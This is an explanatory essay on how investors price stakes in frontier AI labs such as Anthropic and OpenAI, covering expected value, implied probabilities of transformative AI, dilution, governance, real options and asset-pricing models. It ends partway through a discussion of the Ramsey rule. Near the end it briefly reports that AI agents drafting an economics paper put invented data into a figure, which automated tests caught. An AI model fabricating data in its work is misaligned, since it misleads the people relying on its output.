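# How investors price long-shot claims on transformative AI

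## What do investors buy when they buy a stake in an AI lab?

An AI lab is a company whose main business is developing frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. The best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In November 2026 investors valued each at more than a trillion dollars, although both had just reported a quarterly operating loss.

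Investors who buy a stake in an AI lab are paying partly for an existing business, which sells subscriptions and charges companies to run its models in their own software. They are also paying for what the lab may become. Transformative AI is AI that causes large, lasting changes in living standards, whether through growth, displacement of workers or catastrophe. A lab that built it and kept a good share of the profits might earn more than any company has before. Nobody knows how likely that is. How investors price the possibility matters to other people too, because labs spend much of the money they raise on computers to train and run their next models.

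### A lottery of a hundred tickets

An invented lottery shows the shape of the bet. A hat holds a hundred tickets. Forty pay nothing, fifty-nine pay $1 and one pays $100. The expected value of a ticket is the average of all possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

0.40 × $0 + 0.59 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.59

The median payoff, the middle one when the tickets are ranked from worst to best, is $1. The mean is higher because a single ticket raises it. Statisticians call this pattern positive skewness, meaning that most outcomes are poor or modest and a few are very large.

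The one winning ticket contributes $1 of the $1.59. A ticket is therefore a long-shot claim, an asset that owes most of its value to an unlikely, very large payoff. Someone who pays $1.59 pays a fair price in the sense of expected value, but will still lose money 99 times in 100. Someone who pays $3 will lose money just as often, so a single draw is almost no evidence of which buyer overpaid.

The odds also matter a great deal. Replacing one of the empty tickets with a second $100 ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of winning $100, but raises the expected value by more than 60%, to $2.59. Unlike lottery players, who can read the printed odds, each investor in an AI lab has to guess them.

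### Labs with revenue, labs without, and the firms around them

Stakes in pre-product labs, which have raised money at high valuations with little or no revenue, come closest to a pure long-shot claim on transformative AI. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised money in 2025 at a reported $32 billion valuation before it had a product on sale. If the research at such a lab leads nowhere, its investors can fall back on the remaining cash and perhaps the market value of the team.

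Shares in diversified firms that own or supply labs are a much weaker form of the same bet. Google builds its own frontier models and owns shares in Anthropic. Nvidia sells the chips that many labs depend on. Microsoft valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion in October 2025, when Microsoft as a whole was worth about $4 trillion, so $100 of Microsoft stock included roughly $3 of OpenAI. The rest was mostly a claim on businesses that would continue if OpenAI failed.

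Anthropic and OpenAI lie somewhere between, and their positions have changed a lot since 2023. In spring 2023, the press reported valuations of just under $30 billion for OpenAI and about $4 billion for Anthropic, which had hardly any sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that its annualized revenue was about $100 million by the end of that year. It was then raising money at a reported valuation of $18 billion, or around 180 times revenue, so investors were paying almost entirely for what it might achieve later.

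Then revenue grew faster than the valuation. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times the 2024 figure, but it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Revenue in the first three months of 2026 was about as much as in all of 2025. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* reports that by the middle of the year, run-rate revenue (annual revenue extrapolated from a short recent period) had passed $47 billion. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, so the ratio of price to revenue had fallen to about 21. It was still about 22 when Anthropic listed in November.

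At twenty-two times revenue, investors are paying for a great deal of future growth. But if they are wrong about transformative AI, they still own part of a large business, whereas investors who bought in 2023 would have owned very little.

That fallback is less secure than the revenue suggests. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within twelve months. When the total stood at $518 billion, PYMNTS noted that Anthropic must pay most of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Shareholders own what remains after these bills, so they gain the surplus if demand keeps growing, but the bills could consume much of the company's value if demand stalls. Large fixed commitments therefore widen the spread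 of outcomes and make the stake somewhat more like a lottery ticket again.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same accounts more favorably in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He calls the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and the $131 billion it still held of the $141 billion it had raised.

### Prices at the end of 2026

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. On 17 November it was proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83. That gave a fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), which cites Axios. A fully diluted valuation includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The valuation was above the $1.4 trillion Anthropic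 had been aiming for earlier in the month. It was well below the $2 trillion investors had once expected, as the finance writer Pejic (2026) points out in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. The shares have since traded both below the offer price and above $110.

Published valuations are hard to compare without knowing which shares they count. A valuation of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, or $83 a share, implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower total at a higher price, $97 a share, which implies about 13 billion shares. The smaller count probably covers only shares that Anthropic had already issued.

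Reports also differ on how much money the company raised. Pejic gives $107 billion, which matches the 980 million shares plus a private sale alongside the offering. The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, then used an option to buy 147 million more shares. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the total at about $119.5 billion before fees, with $93.5 billion coming from 1.127 billion Class A shares. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, several of which supply Anthropic, paid the other $26.0 billion for Class N shares at the same $83 price. About $2 billion of the total went to selling shareholders and the rest to the company.

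All the shares sold amount to roughly 8% of the fully diluted company. The $1.5 trillion figure comes from applying the price buyers paid for those shares to the other 92% as well.

OpenAI is still private, so it negotiates its valuation with a much smaller group of investors. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). In the autumn it discussed a new round at $1.4 trillion, then lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) describes the round, worth up to $30 billion, as a bridge to a public listing. A week later the target was $20 billion and some investors had reduced their allocations, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). By 11 November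 OpenAI had raised $11 billion of it and postponed any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Reports conflict on whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but for a $20 billion round the difference is under 2%.

The table below shows the two companies' results for July to September 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its amended filing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's come from press accounts of what it told investors, including *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The ratios in the last row are calculated from these figures.

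| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating result, counting pay in shares | loss of $0.6 billion | loss of about $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, without pay in shares | profit of about $2.6 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
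| Valuation divided by four times quarterly revenue | about 22 | about 31 |

Pejic writes that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. The ratio is right if pay in shares counts as a cost for both, but it is so large mainly because Anthropic's loss was close to zero. The adjusted figures, which leave out share pay, are more informative. They show that Anthropic made money, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic's adjusted figure also leaves out about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Investors were nonetheless paying more per dollar of revenue for OpenAI. That could mean that more of its price depends on distant outcomes, although The Straits Times cautions that the two firms have historically calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's own forecasts have also been unreliable. In October it reported annualized revenue of about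 $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Of the nine-month loss, $94 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors came to value Anthropic more highly, its shares and therefore the notes became more valuable, and the company had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

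### What shareholders own, and what they do not

A holder of Anthropic's Class A stock owns a fraction of whatever the company earns after meeting its obligations. Each share also has one vote, but these votes give holders little influence. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects the majority of the board. The seven founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors, so all other shareholders combined cannot outvote them on those matters. Class N shares have the same economic rights as Class A but no vote except where the law requires one.

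Founder control is common in technology companies; The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions Meta and Snap. The trust is more unusual. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, finds no precedent for it at this scale. By Mowshowitz's reading, though, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

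Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. If they do, the discount probably belongs mostly on the largest possible payoffs. The duty may cost shareholders little in an ordinary year, but the decisions in which profit and public benefit conflict most, such as whether to hold back a very powerful model, would tend to arise in the same futures that offer those payoffs.

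OpenAI once had an explicit limit of this kind. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the arm. In the invented lottery, a cap that cut the top prize from $100 to $50 would lower the expected value from $1.59 to $1.09 but leave the median at $1, because only the long shot would pay less.

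OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the board and received a stake of about 26%. It also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Investors can now in principle earn any multiple of their money, but a rise that large would give the Foundation more shares and dilute theirs.

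Anthropic's buyers may have arrived at $83 by weighting each outcome by its probability and accounting for these limits. Or they may have paid extra for a small chance of a very large gain, as lottery players do when they pay $2 for a ticket worth $1.59. Finance researchers have often found investors doing the latter. They call the gap between an asset's price and the value its future payoffs justify "mispricing". The share price is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes a separate estimate of the shares' expected value.

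## What price would expected value alone support?

To judge whether $83 was too much for an Anthropic share, an investor needs an estimate of its value that does not start from its price. Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, describes the standard method in a set of slides. The investor estimates the cash flows expected over the asset's life and discounts them at a rate that reflects their risk. Discounting reduces the value of future money because investors could earn a return elsewhere while they wait. At 12% a year, $3.11 in ten years is worth $1 today.

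For a mature company, analysts usually forecast a single line of cash flows. That works badly for an AI lab, because its possible futures are so far apart that the average may resemble none of them. It is easier to write the futures down separately:

1. List the ways the company could turn out by some future date.
2. Give each outcome a probability and an equity value, meaning what all the company's shares together would be worth.
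3. Subtract the part of the company that later investors and employees will own by then.
4. Average what is left, weighting by probability, and discount it to today.

### A worked example

This example uses a ten-year horizon, a 12% discount rate and a price of $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) implied. The outcomes are invented. Without transformative AI, the company's equity is equally likely to end at $4 trillion or at $0.1 trillion, the latter because expenses used up nearly all its revenue. With transformative AI, it reaches $50 trillion. For comparison, Apple was the most valuable listed company in November 2026 at $5.1 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

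The two ordinary outcomes average $2.05 trillion, which is worth $0.66 trillion today, less than half the price. For $1.5 trillion to be fair, the average over all outcomes has to be 3.11 times as much, or $4.66 trillion. If p is the probability of transformation, then

p × $50 trillion + (1 − p) × $2.05 trillion = $4.66 trillion

and p comes to about 5%. This is an implied probability, the chance of a given outcome that would make today's price fair under stated assumptions. At that probability the $50 trillion outcome supplies nearly 60% of the expected value, so the stake is a long-shot claim even though the company has a large business. Each further percentage point would add about $150 billion to the value today, which is more than Anthropic raised in its IPO and the private sale beside it.

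That calculation leaves out step 3. Suppose the lab sells new shares to pay for computers and pays its staff partly in shares, so that new shareholders own 30% of the company by the end of the decade. Today's holders then get 70% of every outcome, and the implied probability rises to about 10%. The 30% has to be deducted because the $4 trillion and the $50 trillion already include whatever the cash from selling shares helped to build. The sale itself costs existing holders nothing if the price is fair, since the company receives cash for the shares.

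The price already includes some dilution. FutureSearch's *Anthropic and OpenAI IPO Dates and Valuations* (2026) puts Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion fully diluted after its first day of trading, and more than a quarter of that was for shares the company had yet to issue. The $1.5 trillion figure also counts unissued shares, so the 30% dilution in the example would have to come from issuing more shares beyond those.

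A figure of that size is plausible for a lab that burns cash. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had projected a cash shortfall of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. If OpenAI covered the whole shortfall by selling shares at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, the buyers would own about 18% of the company. Existing cash would reduce that percentage, and a lower share price would increase it.

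The payoff matters as much as dilution does. The table gives the implied probability of transformation for the same $1.5 trillion price.

| Equity value with transformative AI | No dilution | 30% dilution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 trillion | 33% | 58% |
| $20 trillion | 15% | 26% |
| $50 trillion | 5% | 10% |
| $100 trillion | 3% | 5% |

### A price fixes a combination

An investor who sees a 3% chance of $100 trillion and one who sees a 33% chance of $10 trillion should pay about the same for the share. We therefore can't infer the market's probability of transformative AI from a share price alone. Even with the other assumptions settled, the price gives only the product of probability and payoff.

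The implied probability depends heavily on those assumptions. If the good ordinary outcome is $8 trillion instead of $4 trillion, the probability in the undiluted $50 trillion case falls from 5% to about 1%. With the $4 trillion outcome, a discount rate of 10% gives 4%, and a rate of 15% gives 8%. Using one rate for every outcome also assumes that investors would value a dollar equally in all of them, which is doubtful if AI has transformed the economy. The implied probability also changes with the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, and ABC News put the company at $2.01 trillion soon afterwards, which implies a probability of about 9%. By the close it was 7%. Five days later the shares were back near $83, and the probability was 5% again. Beliefs about the coming decade may have changed that much in a week, but I would consider other explanations first.

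The implied probability also covers only outcomes in which AI proves transformative and this particular lab's shareholders end up with $50 trillion. An investor who gives the lab a one-in-three chance of being the winner needs to put the chance of transformation at roughly 16% to justify the price. A catastrophe caused by AI would also count as transformative but would add nothing to the value of the shares.

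Corporate spending on AI is just as hard to interpret. Big technology firms invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as a sign of conviction, but notes that a firm may spend because losing to a rival would be disastrous, whatever it believes about timing.

Prices for private labs are less reliable. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that common shares lack, and a headline valuation applies the preferred price to every share. Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, cite research that puts the average headline figure about 48% above the fair value of common shares. Some investors also sell computing to the labs they fund. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that such an investor gains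 from a high valuation both on its stake and when the lab spends the money on the investor's data centers.

### How far an ordinary business could go

Peterson leaves transformation out and works backward from the price in each company's spring 2026 funding round, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. Peterson solves for the revenue each company would need after ten years of steady growth to justify that price, assuming cash flows grow 2% a year from then on.

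With a 15% discount rate and a cash margin that climbs to 25% of revenue, OpenAI would need annual revenue of $1.32 trillion by year ten, and Anthropic would need $1.47 trillion. With a 10% rate and a 40% margin, the requirements drop to $347 billion and $386 billion. The discount rate accounts for more of that drop than the margin does. Doubling current sales lowers the first pair of figures by only 2–3%. About three-quarters of the value comes from cash the companies would earn after year ten.

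Anthropic's price has risen since. At $1.5 trillion, Peterson's formula gives required revenue of about $610 billion on the generous assumptions and $2.3 trillion on the strict ones. The lower figure is somewhat less than Walmart's annual sales, although Walmart keeps far less than 40% of its sales as cash. So a buyer at $83 could have justified the price without believing in transformative AI, by expecting an extraordinarily profitable software company and being willing to wait for it.

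### What limits a lab's share of the gains

AI could make the world much richer and still leave the labs with modest profits. Peterson compares the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify their spring valuations with what the world might spend on AI software and services in 2036. If that spending were $5 trillion, the two companies together would have to collect 56% of it on the strict assumptions or 15% on the generous ones. If it were $2 trillion, they would need more than all of it on the strict assumptions.

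Competition is the most obvious limit. Rivals include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes a commodity trap in which rivals push the price of using a model down toward the cost of running it, while the labs still have to pay for research, staff and training. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the cheaper models already serve corporate buyers just as well. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026 while those models were available, which counts against that view. Peterson adds that running a downloaded model still takes computers, data and engineering, and that firms that give their models away may stop once they catch up.

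Even without a rival, the price of a given piece of work can fall, because better tools for routing requests and reusing earlier results let customers do it for less money. Peterson cites figures from Vercel, a cloud platform where OpenAI's volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026 while the value of that volume at published prices rose only about 15%. These savings are a gain from AI that goes to customers rather than to the labs' shareholders.

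Other companies also take a share. Cloud marketplaces handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and kept about 16% of those sales in fees. In science, the profit may go to whoever owns the laboratory or the drug. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that the biotechnology firm Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, and Ginkgo now sells a product based on them. Neither company has published terms that would give OpenAI a royalty. The robotics company Figure developed its own models after finding OpenAI's interests too broad for its robots' needs.

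Governments could also reduce the payoff. In the worked example, a 30% windfall tax that applied only to the $50 trillion outcome would raise the implied probability from 5% to 8%. Regulation can remove revenue more abruptly. Anthropic's Claude Fable model was under an export suspension from 12 June to 1 July 2026, which led FutureSearch to widen the downside in its valuation forecast. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Governments would probably intervene most in the futures with the most powerful AI, which are the ones where the $50 trillion outcome could occur.

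### Why uncertainty about growth raises value

Uncertainty makes a company harder to value, but it can also make the company worth more. In the simplest formula for valuing a share, the Gordon growth model, the price divided by next year's dividend equals 1/(r − g), where r is the discount rate and g is the rate at which dividends grow forever. With r at 10% and g at 6%, a share is worth 25 times next year's dividend.

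Now suppose that growth is equally likely to be 4% or 8%. The average is still 6%, but the multiple is 16.7 in the slow case and 50 in the fast one, which averages to 33. The multiple is convex in growth, so two extra points add 25 to it, while two fewer subtract only about 8. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives a more extreme case with the same discount rate. A 60% chance of 1% growth and a 40% chance of 9% gives a multiple of about 47, compared with 20 for guaranteed 5% growth, even though expected growth is lower.

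*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi 2004; journal version 2006) applied this reasoning to the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq index peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 and stood at 1,114 in October 2002. Critics had argued that internet companies would have needed implausible growth to justify their prices. Pastor and Veronesi answer that the critics treated the growth rate as known. At a discount rate of 20%, a multiple of 50 requires growth of 18% if the rate is known with certainty. If every growth rate within a range is equally likely, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, an average of about 13% is enough.

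That example is less reassuring than it looks, since most of the share's fair price is itself the price of a long shot. Growth rates above 19% have only about a 7% chance but account for roughly 60% of the value. This happens because the top of the range lies just below the discount rate, where the formula gives multiples in the thousands.

Their full model avoids multiples of that size. It calculates the ratio of market value to book value (the accounting value of shareholders' equity) and assumes that competition will eliminate excess profits at a random date, after 20 years on average for Nasdaq as a whole. The actual ratio at the peak was 8.55. The model gives 4.87 if investors were sure that Nasdaq firms would earn three percentage points more on their equity each year than older companies, and demanded a premium of 3% a year for holding shares in general. Adding uncertainty of about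 3.4 percentage points around that profit forecast raises the model's ratio to the actual one.

Anyone can match a price by assuming enough uncertainty, so Pastor and Veronesi checked their amount of uncertainty against the volatility of the shares. That amount implies annual Nasdaq volatility of about 47%, and the observed volatility was between 41% and 47%. Without uncertainty, the model gives only about 25%.

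They also calculated that Yahoo's price in March 2000 was consistent with a 1 in 152 chance that the company would match Microsoft's record of profitability over the next 12 years. Amazon's price was harder to justify. The model had to assume average profitability ten points above that of older firms, and even then the median forecast was that Amazon's book value would be lower after 15 years than at the start. A few very good outcomes raised the mean, which determines the price.

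### Objections to the uncertainty argument

High volatility is weak evidence for the theory, because a mania would also produce it. Pastor and Veronesi claim only to have shown that the prices can be explained without irrational buying, not to have ruled it out.

Cremers and Yan (2016), in *Uncertainty and Valuations*, devised a sharper test using corporate bonds. A bondholder gets back a fixed sum at most, so uncertainty adds to the risk of default without adding the chance of a large gain. If uncertainty raises a company's share price, it should lower the price of its bonds, whereas general optimism should raise both.

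Cremers and Yan examined American shares and investment-grade bonds from 1994 to 2006. Younger companies, whose prospects investors have had less time to learn about, did have higher share valuations. But their bonds also tended to be more expensive, or no different in price once the comparison allowed for stable differences between firms. Greater disagreement among analysts went with cheaper bonds, as the theory predicts, but also with cheaper shares. None of the eight measures of uncertainty fitted the whole theory well. Cremers and Yan allow that the measures may be bad ones, and Pastor and Veronesi (2016), in *Uncertainty and Valuations: A Comment*, challenged the test. The mixed results remain a difficulty for the theory, because a measure that fails for bonds is not obviously trustworthy for shares.

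Investors may also dislike not knowing the odds. Cremers and Yan point out that people who judge an investment by its worst plausible case would pay less as uncertainty grew, whereas the formula gives a higher price.

In a separate theory published in 2009, Pastor and Veronesi argued that the shares of firms with a new technology can rise and then crash because the technology's risks spread to the whole economy as other firms adopt it. But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its standard settings and found that the crash appears only if the economy must decide on adoption at one preset date. When adoption can happen at any time, prices climb steadily. This criticism does not affect the argument about uncertain growth, which concerns cash flows and does not require a crash.

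If a valuation of an AI lab already includes outcomes of $0.1 trillion, $4 trillion and $50 trillion, adding a premium for uncertainty would count the same upside twice.

### The right to expand or stop

A lab can train a model, look at the results, and then build more data centers or give up, rather than decide today how much to spend over ten years. Economists call such choices real options, after financial options, which give their holder the right but not the obligation to make a trade. Kurz and colleagues argue that ordinary discounting of a single forecast implicitly values the rights to wait, expand and abandon at zero.

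A hypothetical project shows how much the option to wait can matter. Suppose a lab can spend $10 billion on research that has a 10% chance of success, then $100 billion on data centers. The data centers will be worth $400 billion if the research succeeds and $20 billion if it fails. Ignoring discounting, a lab that commits to both stages from the start has an expected loss of $52 billion. A lab that builds the data centers only if the research succeeds has an expected gain of $20 billion.

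The second lab still has a 90% chance of losing $10 billion and a 10% chance of making $290 billion. The bet is positively skewed, even though nobody has overestimated a small probability or enjoyed gambling. Skewed payoffs alone are therefore not evidence that investors are paying too much.

The option's value depends on the lab being free to stop. Anthropic is only partly free, since about 80% of its computing commitments were fixed, according to a Reuters report that Peterson cites. If the invented lab had signed a fixed contract for its data centers, giving up after a failure would save only $20 billion of the $100 billion and forgo data centers worth $20 billion. Unless it could resell the capacity, the option would be worthless and the lab's expected result would again be a loss of $52 billion.

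Rivalry also reduces the option's value, because a lab that waits for better information may lose the market to one that doesn't. Outside shareholders do not hold the option themselves. At Anthropic, the founders, the trust and the managers decide when to stop, and they may want to continue for reasons that have little to do with the share price.

Measurement is also a problem, because no market quotes the odds that a research program will succeed. Kurz and colleagues instead derive them from structured comparisons by a panel of experts. They tried the method on one energy software company and describe the result as a demonstration. They don't yet have evidence that it predicts what buyers eventually pay. An enthusiastic panel could use the same procedure to support almost any valuation. The method's main advantage is that a skeptic can see which probability to dispute.

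## What is money worth if AI transforms the economy?

The 12% discount rate in the worked example above treated a dollar as equally valuable in every outcome, but OpenAI once warned its investors not to count on that. The operating agreement of its for-profit arm advised them to think of an investment as something like a donation, since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. heise online's *Investments are donations* noted the odd reasoning that investors might never get their money's worth because the company had succeeded. OpenAI also put the warning on its web page *Our structure*, but it no longer appears there.

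Anthropic's prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and it devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Catastrophic risks mostly threaten the payoff itself, while OpenAI's warning was about how much a payoff would matter to its recipient.

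### Pricing a dollar in each future

Finance theory handles both problems with one equation:

P = E[M × X]

P is the price today, E stands for expected value, and X is what the asset pays in each possible future. M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one dollar in that future. M is low in futures where people are rich and high where they are poor, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has plenty.

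A common formula for M, ignoring a small extra discount for waiting, is

M = (future consumption ÷ present consumption)^(−γ)

Consumption is what a person spends on living. Risk aversion, written γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to that person as their consumption rises. If γ is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much when consumption doubles and one hundredth as much when it rises tenfold. The dollar is worth about three times as much if γ is 4 and consumption falls by 25%, and it is worth nothing after human extinction, whatever γ is.

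The last column of the table repeats the earlier example of a $1.5 trillion lab with a $50 trillion payoff and no dilution, changing only the weight on that payoff.

| Buyer's consumption after transformation | Risk aversion | Value of a dollar there | Probability needed to justify the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | any | 1 | 5% |
| Doubles | 2 | 1/4 | 25% |
| Rises tenfold | 2 | 1/100 | none is high enough |
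| Falls by a quarter | 4 | about 3.2 | under 2% |

In the tenfold case, $50 trillion is worth no more than $0.5 trillion would be in an ordinary future. A higher chance of transformation then lowers the share's value, even though the lab wins.

### Shares as insurance against AI

The formula uses the buyer's own consumption, which may fall while the economy booms. *Hedging the Singularity*, by Federal Reserve Board economist Chen (2026), builds a model around that possibility.

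In the model, a typical household trades public shares and depends heavily on income from work. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden and dramatic improvement in AI. If it happens, the economy's total consumption rises by 50% but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 75% of what it did before. The gains go to people who own private AI capital, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted firms. Some of that capital belongs to companies that nobody has started yet. The household would like to own private AI capital as protection but can't buy it.

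Public AI stocks are the nearest substitute. They begin with 15% of all dividends and would jump to 32% of a larger total, so their dividends would grow to 3.2 times the old level. Dividends on other stocks would grow to only 1.2 times. With Chen's values for the household's loss, the ratio of price to annual dividend is approximately

P/D = A ÷ (1 − A)

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × 0.75^(−γ) × Γ]

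The part before the square brackets combines the household's patience (β = 0.96), ordinary growth (g = 2%) and risk aversion (γ = 4), and comes to about 0.90. Inside the brackets, p is the annual chance of a singularity and ξ is the chance that it causes extinction. The factor 0.75^(−γ) is the value of a dollar to the poorer household, about 3.2 again, and Γ is the growth in the stock's dividends. A 1% chance of a singularity adds about 0.10 to the bracket for AI stocks and 0.04 for other stocks. These additions are small, but they move the price a lot because A is already close to 1.

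| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price ÷ dividend, AI stocks | Price ÷ dividend, other stocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

With no singularity risk, both kinds of stock would trade at about 9.5 times dividends. The possibility of extinction lowers both price-dividend ratios because investors who die can't benefit from insurance.

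The figures in the table come from a more exact calculation than the formula, which is inaccurate for AI stocks at these settings. The formula assumes that every later singularity would triple these stocks' dividends again, which can't happen once they pay a large part of all dividends. It gives a ratio of 76, while the more exact calculation gives 26.5.

Nearly all of the premium comes from the household's loss. If the household kept its share, so that its consumption rose by 50% along with everyone else's, the same equations would price AI stocks at about 9.1 times dividends and other stocks at about 8.8. In this model, buyers can rationally pay 26.5 times dividends and accept poor average returns for the same reason that homeowners buy fire insurance. Hedging is therefore an alternative to the lottery explanation of high AI prices.

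Chen's argument is weak in assuming that the people who would gain most from AI do not set the prices of public stocks. Wealthy people own most shares, and many of them would gain from an AI boom. A dollar after transformation would be worth less to them than a dollar today, so they would pay less for AI stocks than the displaced household does. Anthropic's listing has also let ordinary investors buy into a leading lab, which in Chen's framework should shrink the premium somewhat, though they still can't buy the founders' stakes or companies that don't exist yet.

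### When households would rather block AI

Displaced households might prefer that nobody build the technology. In an extension of the model, Chen lets the household stop AI development by permanently giving up 1% of its consumption. In this version, a singularity is good for the household 70% of the time and bad 30% of the time. The economy grows by half either way, so the winners could compensate the losers. The household still blocks development because it can't insure against the bad outcome. If it could buy the private AI capital, it would allow development. Some calls to slow AI may therefore come from people who face a loss they can't insure against.

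This result needs more caution than the price table. Chen writes in the preface that Proposition 3, which states the result formally, is incorrect as written because the extension still includes a risk of extinction. The proposition holds without that risk. The paper also assigns extinction a utility of zero, while its formula gives every living standard a negative utility, which makes extinction better than any life the household could lead.

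The numerical example also uses a risk aversion of 10, while the price table uses 4. With extinction removed, the household blocks development only if its risk aversion is roughly 9 or higher. The household in the price table, which pays 26.5 times dividends for AI stocks, would therefore let development proceed.

AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the paper, working from Chen's page-and-a-half outline and a set of automated tests. Chen wrote the preface and corrected a few errors by hand. The tests caught invented data in an early version of the opening figure but missed the flaw in Proposition 3, which Chen traces to the outline. The price ratios do follow from the stated equations.

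Government transfers would weaken both the urge to block AI and the demand for AI stocks. Chen considers a much larger singularity in which output rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the consumption of AI owners would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted. Households that expected such help would have less need for AI stocks as insurance, so a credible promise to share the gains could lower AI share prices before anyone paid the tax. Without transfers, the model has no finite price for AI stocks in this case, which is a good reason not to rely on its exact numbers.

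### What interest rates should do

A share price reflects beliefs about both M and the company's profits. A safe bond pays one dollar whatever happens, so X is 1 and the bond's price is just the average of M. When that average rises, the bond has a lower yield, which is the annual return from buying it today and holding it until it pays out.

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used bond yields to argue that markets were not expecting transformative AI soon. They posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI risk write, and later developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Its core is the Ramsey rule:

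r = ρ + γg

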